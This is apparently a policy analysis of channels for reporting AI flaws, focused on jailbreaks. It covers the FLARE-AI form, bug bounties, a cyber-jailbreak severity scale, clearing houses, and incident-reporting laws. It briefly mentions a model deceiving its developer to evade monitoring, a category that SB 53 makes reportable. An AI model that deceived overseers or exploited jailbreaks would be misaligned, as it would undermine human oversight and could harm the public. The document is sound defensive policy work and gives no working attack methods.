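FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues built after comparing the 12 existing systems, is an open-source form for reporting flaws in any general-purpose AI system. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, announced a working demonstration on 1 July. Its site also lists 15 reporting systems and explains when to use each. The form works like this:

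1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material.
2. The answers about harm and intent sort the report into one of four types (real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard), and the form then shows only the questions that fit.
3. The reporter fills in six required fields, which cover the reporter, the system, the kind of flaw, a description, the impact and the time. With the optional fields, the total can reach 30.
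4. The software suggests policies that the flaw may breach and organisations that should hear about it. Naming a model, for instance, adds its developer to the list.
5. The reporter downloads the report in a format that other software can read, and chooses who gets it.

The form has six required fields, compared with four on OpenAI's security bounty form, but it saves time when a flaw affects several companies. Zhu and colleagues think that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more with the existing forms.

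The optional fields are a compromise between recipients, who asked for more detail during the consultation, and reporters, who asked for less. One of these fields covers whether the reporter has already gone public or soon will. Recipients called this information critical for deciding what to handle first, but only two of the existing forms include it.

The team renamed the "Policy violations" field to "Potential policy violations" because the original name sounded like an admission of wrongdoing by the reporter. It also added an "unknown" option for people who can't say which model they were using.

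Contact details should be optional. Anonymity helps people who fear losing their accounts, but it prevents staff from asking follow-up questions or telling the reporter about a fix. A case number with a private message page would solve most of this problem. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel recommend an interface that lets anonymous reporters stay in touch while the company reproduces and fixes the flaw. They note that many companies offer only an email address, which can't do this. Staff may still be able to trace the reporter's account through the log, so a company that promises anonymity should also promise not to trace it.

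If a person answers "yes" to the question about child sexual abuse material, FLARE-AI stops the report and directs them to the proper authorities. Child-safety experts had recommended sending the evidence to a body such as NCMEC and a cleaned-up note through FLARE-AI. Longpre and colleagues instead chose to block such reports entirely. That protects the reporter and the recipients, but the developer won't learn through FLARE-AI that its model produced the material. If the note contained only the model's name and a ticked box, it would carry little legal risk, and the developer would know which model to investigate.

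The FLARE-AI demonstration delivers reports to only a few organisations that have agreed to receive them. For other organisations, the reporter gets a file and a list of places to send it. Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads more people to report. In the user tests, security researchers filed reports on real flaws they had found earlier. The tests showed where the form confused people, but they can't show whether it would lead others to report, because the participants had already agreed to do so.

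### Safe harbour, and what pilots get

A safe harbour addresses the fear of admitting a breach of the rules, but its wording determines whom it protects. In its security bounty rules, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that it considers, in its "sole determination", to be in good faith. It generally presumes good faith if people follow its guidelines, which include testing "for the sole purpose" of finding and reporting a vulnerability. A hobbyist who finds something serious while playing around doesn't meet that guideline. The promise also covers only legal action, while an ordinary user probably worries more about losing their account.

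Longpre and Appel propose that companies take legal action against a researcher only if they have evidence that the researcher broke the rules of engagement, which puts the burden of proof on the company. They and their co-authors also want researchers protected from punitive account bans, according to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025).

A fraudster who suspects that monitoring has detected them could abuse a broad promise by sending in a report and claiming protection. The company could limit the promise to people who report before it contacts them, and to the testing they describe.

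Aviation has offered limited immunity in exchange for safety reports for half a century. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report unsafe events to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA started its own scheme in 1975, but many pilots distrusted a regulator that could suspend their licences, and NASA took over the following year. NASA can't punish anyone, and it removes names before sharing a report. The FAA generally won't fine or suspend a pilot who files within ten days, provided the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident.

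AI developers could copy the independent recipient fairly directly. The immunity rule would work poorly for them because it excludes deliberate violations, and all probing is deliberate. A developer would need a different rule, perhaps one that protects anyone who neither used a harmful answer nor passed it on.

NASA also publishes extracts from the reports in a regular bulletin, *Callback*, so people in aviation can see that somebody reads them. The scheme combines confidentiality, immunity and feedback, so its record can't show how much each adds to people's willingness to report.

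### Replies and severity ratings

Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports to its security bounty within three business days. An acknowledgement takes little effort, but if it is automated, the reporter still doesn't know whether anyone has read the report. A second reply with a standard outcome such as "duplicate", as one forum user proposed, would do more to keep people reporting. Sending it takes staff time, and a company may worry that confirming a flaw will show an attacker what works or give a court evidence of what the company knew. A reply of "duplicate" reveals fairly little to either an attacker or a court.

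A public severity scale lets people judge whether a finding matters before they report it, and gives them grounds to object if the company dismisses it. The dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows what can happen without one. After a report of a jailbreak, the US government blocked foreign access to the model, and Anthropic then switched it off for everyone. In Techzine's *'Fix this code'*, the security researcher Katie Moussouris, who says she was the only outside expert to read the report, argues that there was no jailbreak and that the testers had got the model to do ordinary defensive work. Anthropic called it a borderline case and said that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. The company stood to benefit from that conclusion, though Moussouris reached a similar one.

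Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic then began work on a shared scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic has published an early draft, which scores a cyber jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have |
| Breadth | It works on more targets, tasks or kinds of attack |
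| Ease of weaponization | Someone who knows the method needs less effort and skill to use it |
| Discoverability | Attackers can find the method more easily, or it is already public |

The scores together give a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the rating is CJS-0. Staff can raise the calculated level but not lower it. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. Assuming no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, the jailbreak would have been serious then. Today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

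A jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero on the discoverability axis, while one that is already public gets the maximum score. The same finding can therefore move up the scale once the reporter posts it online. That makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but if staff handle the highest levels first, reporters who keep their findings confidential wait longer. Two ratings would avoid this, one for how bad the jailbreak would be if it spread and one for how urgent it is now.

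The developer also judges reports about its own systems. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest allowing appeals to an independent expert. The developer's leadership would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and published statistics would include these decisions.

### Money and secrecy

OpenAI and Anthropic accept jailbreaks on very different terms. The terms also differ between Anthropic's own programmes for biology and cybersecurity:

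| | OpenAI, biology | Anthropic, biology | Anthropic, cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can submit** | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
| **What it accepts** | Universal jailbreaks that beat a set challenge | Universal jailbreaks that answer a set of harmful questions | Possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 |
| **Top reward** | $50,000 | $35,000 | None |
| **Non-disclosure agreement** | Yes | Yes, even after a fix | No |
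| **Publication** | Covered by the agreement | With Anthropic's consent | After agreeing the timing |
| **Telling other developers** | Unclear | With Anthropic's consent | Allowed |

OpenAI (2026) turned its biology bounty into an ongoing programme in July and doubled the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000. Anthropic's biology programme gives participants free access to a version of the model for testing (*Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, 2026). Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the terms of the cyber channel.

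Payment gives people a reason to do tedious work and to report a jailbreak instead of selling it to someone who would use it. However, it mostly rewards new searches and does less to encourage reports from people who have already found something. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which set the rules for the earlier version, required a single prompt that got answers to all five test questions in one product, Codex Desktop. Someone who had come across a jailbreak in ordinary ChatGPT would have had to apply, wait, sign the agreement and get the method to work in Codex Desktop too. Only the first person to clear all five questions would have earned the full $25,000.

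Neither company seems to have published how many valid reports these programmes have received. The closest available evidence is from an earlier Anthropic contest. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 participants had more than 300,000 chat interactions with the model, and four teams shared $55,000. One team passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak, and another nearly did. The contest found what Anthropic was looking for, but most participants won nothing, so money alone may not keep them coming back.

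An unpaid channel without a non-disclosure agreement suits researchers who want to publish, and people who have a finding to report but don't want to join a programme. Nobody can say which design gets more serious reports until both companies publish results. Even then the comparison would be poor, because finding a biology jailbreak is a different task from finding a cyber one.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between Anthropic's two programmes to outside pressure after the Fable 5 dispute, not to the severity of the risk. The timing fits, but there is also a stronger case for secrecy in biology, because blocking a jailbreak doesn't recall weapon instructions that somebody has already copied. That justifies withholding harmful answers and working prompts, but not a permanent ban on announcing that a jailbreak existed and that the company fixed it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave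 would let researchers publish at that level of detail once the jailbreak is fixed or a set period has passed, and let them warn governments and other affected developers immediately.

Anthropic sets much shorter deadlines when it reports flaws in other people's software. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) says that from January 2027 the company will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, down from 90. The company reasons that if one model finds a bug, another probably will too. The same is true of jailbreaks. However, a software patch usually closes a particular hole, while a blocked jailbreak may have similar versions that still work. This could justify waiting longer to publish the details, but hardly waiting indefinitely.

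### One report for several developers

When a flaw affects several companies, Anthropic asks people to report it to each one separately. A clearing house would take a single report and pass it on. Longpre and Appel propose one called a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would send reports to developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies, and to the public after a delay. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's version would also grade severity, pay rewards funded by developers, and publish how long each company took to fix its flaws. CERT/CC has coordinated reports of ordinary software flaws in a similar way since 1988, and FLARE-AI can prepare reports in CERT/CC's format.

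The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has already brokered an information-sharing agreement among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish how much its members use the agreement. Without that information, a researcher can't assume that a warning to one member reaches the others.

Google objects that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool for jailbreaks and says that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" (quoted in Barton-Cooper and Gleave). There is some evidence that individual reports can still lead to fixes. OpenAI says that the UK's AI Security Institute sent it more than a dozen detailed reports in 2025, and that some led to engineering fixes. The institute met OpenAI's staff roughly weekly and had test versions built for it, so a stranger's report might achieve less. Even before there is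 a fix, staff can add a reported method to their monitoring and log searches, which moves some attempts out of group *d*.

A harder objection is that a clearing house would spread working methods. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each recipient has an independent 1% chance of leaking a report. If one company receives it, the risk is 1%. If twelve do, the risk that at least one leaks it is

1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11%

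A clearing house that kept every report would also attract thieves. FLARE-AI reduces that danger because it doesn't store reports centrally, but the copies it sends out can still leak. The clearing house could first send a general description, then release the working prompt only to developers whose models have the flaw. If three of the twelve do, the risk of a leak falls to about 3%. Somebody, perhaps the clearing house, would have to test the other nine without revealing the method. Telling the developer does less good when people have already downloaded the model, because the developer can't change their copies.

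Poor reports can also flood a channel. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the small team behind the widely used data transfer tool curl, ended curl's bug bounty in January 2026 after a stream of poor reports written with AI. Ending a bounty gives people less reason to send in guesses, but it also leaves people who do careful work unpaid.

Good reports can overwhelm people too. Inc. Russia describes Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic used an AI model to look for flaws in open-source software. Outside firms checked 1,752 of the likely serious findings and confirmed 90.6% as real. Some of the software's volunteer maintainers still asked Anthropic to slow down. Maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

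When Anthropic sends reports to maintainers, it now aims to have people review them and to send them no faster than the maintainers can handle. When it receives reports, it asks for a working demonstration and may close AI-written ones that are false or merely theoretical. Requiring proof would turn away some honest users who can't repeat what they saw, unless a button had saved the conversation. Security researchers advised Longpre and colleagues to group reports by meaning, because near-copies with slightly different prompts could otherwise fill the queue.

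A clearing house could ease floods of reports by checking each one once, so that twelve companies don't each have to. But if it forwarded everything automatically, it could make floods worse by sending one careless message to all twelve. Because people remain exposed while reports are being checked, the clearing house could forward apparently severe ones immediately, marked as unchecked, and hold the rest until it has checked them.

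### Testing whether the channel works

The most direct test is whether users report a larger share of the serious new methods that staff find independently in the logs. In the invented example, users had reported 3 of 15, or 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 40%, the developer would need about 80 such methods before the change and 80 after it. Collecting that many at 15 a year would take more than ten years, so the developer needs other measures in the meantime.

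**Reporting rate.** Suppose a new button goes live and reports rise from 250 a year to 320. If attempts rose from 500,000 to 640,000, the reporting rate is still 0.05% and the button has achieved nothing. A fairer test shows the new button to a random half of accounts. Both halves should make about the same number of attempts, so the developer can compare their reports without knowing how many attempts monitoring misses. If the old design brings in 125 reports in a year and the new one 160, the difference of 35 is about twice its standard error:

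√(125 + 160) ≈ 17

Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 25, as long as the reports come from different people. If a few hobbyists send most of the reports, the developer should count reporters instead. A safe harbour is harder to test this way, since a developer can't sensibly promise it to only half its users. Instead, it has to compare the reporting rate before and after introducing the safe harbour, estimating the number of attempts the same way both times.

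Time to acknowledgement should be measured up to the first reply from a person. If staff answer 60 of 100 reports within a week, half of those within two days, and never answer the other 40, the company could truthfully announce a median reply time of two days by leaving out the unanswered reports. "60% of reports had a reply within a week" is harder to misread.

Staff can send harmless test reports through every button, form and address and count how many reach the right team. This measures delivery (*p*₄), the last step from attempt to report. The Center for Countering Digital Hate tested something similar from outside by sending 20 reports to OpenAI, though outsiders can see only the replies.

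The developer can measure how many people who sent a valid first report send another within a year, though some won't because they found nothing else. It can also test whether detailed replies encourage repeat reports by randomly assigning each person a detailed or a short reply, so that everyone still gets an answer. Without random assignment, the comparison would be misleading if staff write more to the best researchers.

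The share of reports that describe new flaws can fall when a channel improves. Suppose an easier form raises the number of reports from 100 to 300 and the number of new flaws among them from 20 to 30. The share drops from 20% to 10%, but the developer hears of ten more flaws. If each report takes half an hour to check, the 200 extra reports take 100 hours, or ten hours for each additional flaw. Ten hours is little time to spend on learning of a universal jailbreak but a lot to spend on each new way to make a chatbot swear, so the developer should also publish the number of new flaws by severity.

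## What incident-reporting laws and databases capture

Since 2024, the EU and three American states have passed laws that require AI developers to report certain incidents to a government. Three hypothetical cases, in which the user never tells the developer, can test whether such a law would reveal the attempt. In the first, a user asks a chatbot how to make a poison, tries several wordings and gets only refusals. In the second, a user gets the instructions with a jailbreak, reads them and does nothing more. In the third, a user follows the instructions and puts three people in intensive care.

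A duty to report nearly always starts when the developer learns of an incident. Governments can therefore use these laws to get information that companies already have, but usually not to discover attempts in group *d*, which nobody reported and monitoring missed.

### The EU AI Act

Both reporting duties in the EU AI Act depend on its definition of a serious incident. The Act defines this as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The poisoning meets this definition, but the refused request and instructions that nobody used do not.

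Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened. Providers have at most 15 days after becoming aware of an incident, or ten for a death and two for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement. Longpre and colleagues cite Article 73 as a sign that governments are starting to require incident reporting. But a general chatbot isn't high-risk just because somebody could misuse it, so even the poisoning would normally fall outside this article.

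Article 73 also applies to little so far. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments that took effect on 27 July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

Article 55 matters more for chatbots. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show compliance, sets reporting deadlines of two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

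The developer would have to report the poisoning under Article 55 if it learned that its model had contributed. The code makes the developer somewhat more likely to find out, because companies that sign it agree to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. Their reports should also cover the inputs involved, any safeguards that were bypassed, and related patterns such as near-miss data. The AI Office could therefore learn of the second user's jailbreak, but only as background in a report on someone else's poisoning.

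### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers developers of "frontier" models, meaning general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to the model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
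- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The list doesn't include a user deceiving a model. A jailbreak can qualify only under the second item, which concerns catastrophic risk. That means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or serious crime, or evaded its developer's or user's control. Information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form doesn't count.

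The poisoning probably doesn't meet the definition. A lawyer could argue that the risk was catastrophic even though the attack injured only three people, since the text refers to "harm" from such a risk without repeating the threshold. That argument would fail if the poison's recipe were in any library. The definition also seems to exclude an attack on a hospital by a hacker who used a jailbroken model only for advice, however many patients die, because a human directed the attack.

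New York's law uses the same definition. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that one has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe one has. A company therefore can't gain time by delaying its formal decision, but the 72 hours never start for a conversation that nobody has examined. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

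Illinois followed with SB 315, now *Public Act 104-0538*, whose definition begins with the same item about model weights. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law's core requirements as substantially the same as those of the other two states.

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Time limit | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | 15 days; 10 or 2 in some cases | December 2027 or August 2028 |
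| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk, to the AI Office | Without undue delay; 2–15 days under the code | August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers, to the state emergency management agency and the Attorney General | 72 hours | Apparently January 2028 |

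All three states shorten the limit to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In California and New York, this urgent report goes to an authority suited to the incident, such as the police. The Illinois date is uncertain because Davis Wright Tremaine gives 1 January 2028 before a list of duties, and the date may apply only to the first, publishing a safety framework. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) is the source for who receives the reports in Illinois.

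California already runs a portal where the public can also report incidents confidentially, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a similar plan in Illinois. This might suit someone who has found a dangerous jailbreak and fears losing an account. But the person must explain why the event is a critical safety incident, and a jailbreak that caused no harm doesn't qualify. California's officials must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. SB 53 lets them pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and state agencies, but doesn't mention passing them to the developer, the only party that can fix the flaw.

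Two less prominent provisions could do more to reveal hidden attempts. California and New York require developers to publish a way for people to contact them with each new frontier model, which might slightly raise the share of users who know of a reporting channel. Large developers, those with revenue above $500 million a year, must also publish how they identify critical safety incidents and follow that plan. In California, a large developer that breaks its plan or fails to report an incident risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation. A company that promises to search its logs for weapons-related jailbreaks would then have a legal reason to keep searching.

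From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without company names. New York's first summary is due a year later, and Illinois's is due in January 2029, according to Carahsoft, a technology reseller. If California's first summary contains no incidents, that won't be evidence that few people probe AI systems.

### Bills in Congress

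A federal bill, the U.S. Congress' *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), would cover the second case, the jailbreak that hurt nobody. Representatives Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer introduced it as H.R. 9333 on 18 June. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) defines a flaw much as FLARE-AI does, so a jailbreak can count even if nobody intended or caused harm.

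The bill would direct NIST to agree on common definitions with companies, academics and other groups, support technical standards and ways to rank flaws by severity, and set up a national database or adapt an existing one. NIST would have to report the results to Congress within three years. The plan is modeled on NIST's existing database of software vulnerabilities, according to the Office of Rep. Deborah Ross' *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*.

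All reporting would be voluntary, so the second user could still stay silent. The sponsors describe a programme through which developers disclose flaws in their own models. The committee's text also mentions academics and non-profits, but not ordinary users. A database of flaws wouldn't count attempts either, since a jailbreak that 5,000 people copy would presumably be one entry. It could still help with counting, because developers' figures are easier to compare when they use the same definitions.

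The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9333 with no votes against, but the full House had apparently not voted on it by mid-September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the committee's bills from a wider AI package had reached the floor, though it doesn't name H.R. 9333. Representative Jay Obernolte, who leads the package, hoped for a combined vote in December.

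The same package could displace the state laws. Its FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, would require frontier developers to report safety incidents to the federal government. A co-sponsor's office says the act would federalise the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

A separate bill by Representative Nathaniel Moran would give developers of designated models seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities as well as incidents, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. If the second user's jailbreak revealed that a model could help with a chemical weapon, the developer might have to report it even though nobody was hurt, but it would first have to find the conversation.

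### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

On 31 August 2026, the EU designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, which could give outsiders a way to look for probing that OpenAI hasn't found. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT had passed 120 million in late 2025 (Slaughter and May, 2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties.

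**Risk assessment.** Article 34 of the Act requires OpenAI to assess systemic risks every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. These risks include illegal content and harm to public security, minors and people's health. The company must also consider deliberate manipulation of its service, which could reasonably include jailbreaks. But the article doesn't require an estimate of how often people get round the safeguards, so OpenAI could describe the problem without numbers.

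Article 37 of the Act requires independent audits of very large search engines as well as platforms, so OpenAI must pay for one at least once a year. Slaughter and May mention these audits only for Reddit and Roblox, which the Commission designated on the same day as OpenAI's service. Auditors check whether a company has met its duties under the Act, so they could ask how OpenAI knows that its safeguards work. A count of flagged accounts would be a poor answer, but it is unclear whether auditors will press for a sample of unflagged conversations.

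Researchers vetted by the authorities can request data to study systemic risks. A team could propose to label a random sample of conversations in a secure environment and publish only the totals, which would give the first independent estimate of probing on a major chatbot. Privacy is a harder obstacle to this than trade secrets or security. OpenAI could ask the authorities to change a request that would expose trade secrets or seriously weaken its security, but a percentage would do neither, though a list of working jailbreaks might.

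The designation could therefore lead to counts, but only if OpenAI, an auditor or a researcher decides to produce them. The regular figures on notices and enforcement actions won't provide them.

### Databases that depend on the news

Anyone can submit a link or a description to the AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. Editors then decide whether it describes a new incident or one already in the database. Most entries start from published articles. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is more automated. It searches the news and uses software to select and group articles about harm, or plausible harm, from AI.

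Longpre and colleagues list both systems as covering hazards and vulnerabilities as well as incidents, so the second user's jailbreak could qualify. But for an event to reach them, somebody has to notice it, connect it to an AI system and tell a journalist, and the journalist has to think it worth a story. That jailbreak fails at the first step because only the user knows about it. A jailbreak can make the news without hurting anyone, as the one in Claude Fable 5 did in June 2026, but in that case a person had already reported it.

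Even the poisoning could be missing from incident databases. Newspapers will cover it, but nobody will record it as an AI incident if the police never look at the attacker's chat history.

News-based counts also depend on what journalists choose to cover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot receives 500,000 attempts a year, 50 of them lead to visible harm, and newspapers connect ten of those to the chatbot. The database then holds 0.002% of the attempts. If newspapers cover 20 the following year because chatbots have become a bigger story, the number of entries doubles although nothing else has changed. Such a database is useful for learning what kinds of harm occur, but not for estimating how common attempts are.

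The table shows whether each regime would bring the three cases to light.

| Regime | Refused request | Jailbreak, no harm | Jailbreak, three people badly hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No | No | Only if the system is high-risk and the provider finds out |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | No | Only as background to a serious incident | Yes, if the developer finds out |
| California, New York, Illinois | No | No | Probably not |
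| H.R. 9333 (not yet law) | No | If somebody volunteers it | If somebody volunteers it |
| Digital Services Act | Possibly, within a count | Possibly, within a count | Possibly, within a count |
| AI Incident Database | Very unlikely | If somebody submits it | If the AI link becomes public |
| OECD monitor | Very unlikely | If the press covers it | If the press reports the AI link |

### Requiring counts of attempts or near misses

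A legislature could instead require developers to estimate how many attempts and near misses they have. Some proposals would do part of this. In 2024, Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis proposed a federal database of AI security breaches that would include near misses. The Federation of American Scientists has published a proposal for a national incident hub that would use the OECD's definitions, which cover situations likely to cause harm as well as confirmed harm. But both would collect individual cases rather than estimates, so someone would have to notice and report each one.

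A rule could require each large developer to report three yearly totals: attempts, successful attempts, and near misses. A near miss would be a successful attempt whose answer could have helped someone do serious harm, where no harm is known to have followed. For the invented chatbot in the worked example, the totals would be 500,000, 200,000 and at most 2,000. A regulator could watch for a rise in near misses before anyone was hurt, without reading a separate report on each one.

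One objection is that companies would use different units and disagree about doubtful cases. A regulator could set the unit and the period, have every company label the same few thousand artificial conversations, and publish the results to show where their labelling differs. A roleplay app and a coding tool still wouldn't be comparable, so trends within one product would be more informative than rankings between companies.

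A more serious objection is that the rule would reward companies for not looking for attempts. Suppose two companies each have 500,000 attempts, and one catches 80% while the other catches 20%. If both publish only what they caught, the careful company reports 400,000 and the careless one 100,000. The rule should therefore require an estimate that includes missed attempts, based on a random sample of unflagged conversations. Both companies should then report about 500,000. A company could still lower its estimate by labelling leniently, but an auditor could detect this by relabelling part of the sample. The company could also delete its logs sooner, leaving less to sample, and an audit wouldn't solve that.

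The regulator could give companies less reason to hide attempts by publishing only a combined figure for all companies, as California will do for critical safety incidents. But the public then couldn't tell whose safeguards were failing.

The privacy objection is that companies would have to read private conversations on a government's orders to produce a total, even though the total identifies nobody. People who accept a company's own checks for abuse may feel differently about checks ordered by a government. The law could forbid companies to hand over anything except totals or to use the sample to ban users. But requiring companies to keep logs longer would strengthen the objection.

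Cost is probably the weakest objection for large companies. The worked example of sampling flagged and unflagged conversations took 11,000 labels. At two minutes each, one person would need about 370 hours, or ten weeks, to do the labelling. Ten separate estimates, for different products or languages, would take one person about two years, which a company with more than $500 million in revenue can afford. Lawyers and auditors might well cost more than the labelling. A small company could find even one estimate a burden, so the rule could exempt it, but then there would be no figures for the products where monitoring may be weakest.
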